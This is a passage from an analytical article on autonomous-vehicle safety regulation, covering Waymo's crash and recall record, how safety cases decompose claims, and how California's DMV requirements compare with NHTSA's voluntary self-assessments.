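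Waymo's later record gives the study some support, although it doesn't test the 82% figure. Its cars have had far fewer serious crashes than expected from the human benchmark, and in the fatal 2025 crash in Tempe, a motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind, much as in the three unchanged simulations. The strongest evidence against relying on simulation is the failure of the June 2026 freeway remedy, which Waymo had presumably tested in simulation.

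### The safety case

A safety case is supposed to bring all this evidence together. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. To argue that a car will not drive into deep water, for example, a company has to show that the sensors detect the water, the software commands a stop, and the car can stop in time. A reviewer might then notice that the company tested the second claim only on slow streets. The San Antonio car failed on that claim, on a road with a 40 mph limit.

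California now requires a company to describe its safety case when it applies for a driverless testing or deployment permit. The description must cover 14 topics, including the operational design domain, maintenance, remote assistance and what happens after a crash. The company must also describe its evidence on functional safety, which concerns broken parts, and on the safety of the intended function, which concerns dangerous behavior by cars that are working as designed. The takeover beside the van, which the system failure reports might miss, is an example of the second kind of problem.

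The best argument for safety cases is that they can address dangers a fleet has not yet encountered. A crash rate from Phoenix does not show how safely the cars would drive in snow, but a sound safety case for Denver would have to include evidence about snow or exclude it from the operational design domain. California's rules also require companies to report the average and maximum communication delays between the cars and remote staff, and to summarize response times. An assessor could use these figures to ask what would happen if half of a city's traffic lights went out.

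The requirement is also much stronger than the federal one. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. These are voluntary, most are general descriptions of the product, and the agency does not approve or comment on them. Some commenters told the DMV that its definition went further than industry standards, but the DMV kept it.

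Critics can reply that the company writes its own safety case, chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and has a large financial stake in the conclusion. An honest safety case states the limits of its evidence, but California's wording lets companies be vague about them. The section on testing "may include" how the company covers unidentified dangers, and the section on use "may include" a list of likely hazards.

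The DMV also receives a description of the evidence rather than all of the evidence, which it said could be "highly technical and voluminous". Reviewing everything would be slow, but a summary can hide the slow streets in the flood example. The DMV can ask for more information and bring in outside experts, who must keep company secrets, but it is not required to do either. The public will not be able to check how closely the DMV reviewed the evidence.

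A safety case can also go out of date. The DMV had proposed that companies send a revised version within ten business days of any material change, but dropped this after companies complained that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. Companies now submit a description of the safety case with an application or when the DMV asks for one. If a company changes its software between submissions, as Waymo did when it introduced the school bus fault in August 2025, the DMV may be relying on a safety case for software the cars no longer run. Some changes, such as extending paid service to a new area, do require a new application, for which the company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

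Nobody appears to have tested whether companies with better safety cases later have fewer crashes. Most safety cases are private, and there are too few driverless companies for a convincing comparison. Waymo has used a safety case to decide when its cars are ready, and has since had a very low injury rate but also five recalls in a year. That record would fit a process that handles common dangers well and conflicts between rules less well, but it comes from only one company.

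Regulators could learn more by asking companies for claims that later driving could prove wrong. California requires a company to show that its cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define that term, according to Inside Global Tech. A claim that the cars will enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed freeway lanes would be easier to check. The DMV could compare it with the company's own count of closures and suspend freeway driving if the cars did worse.
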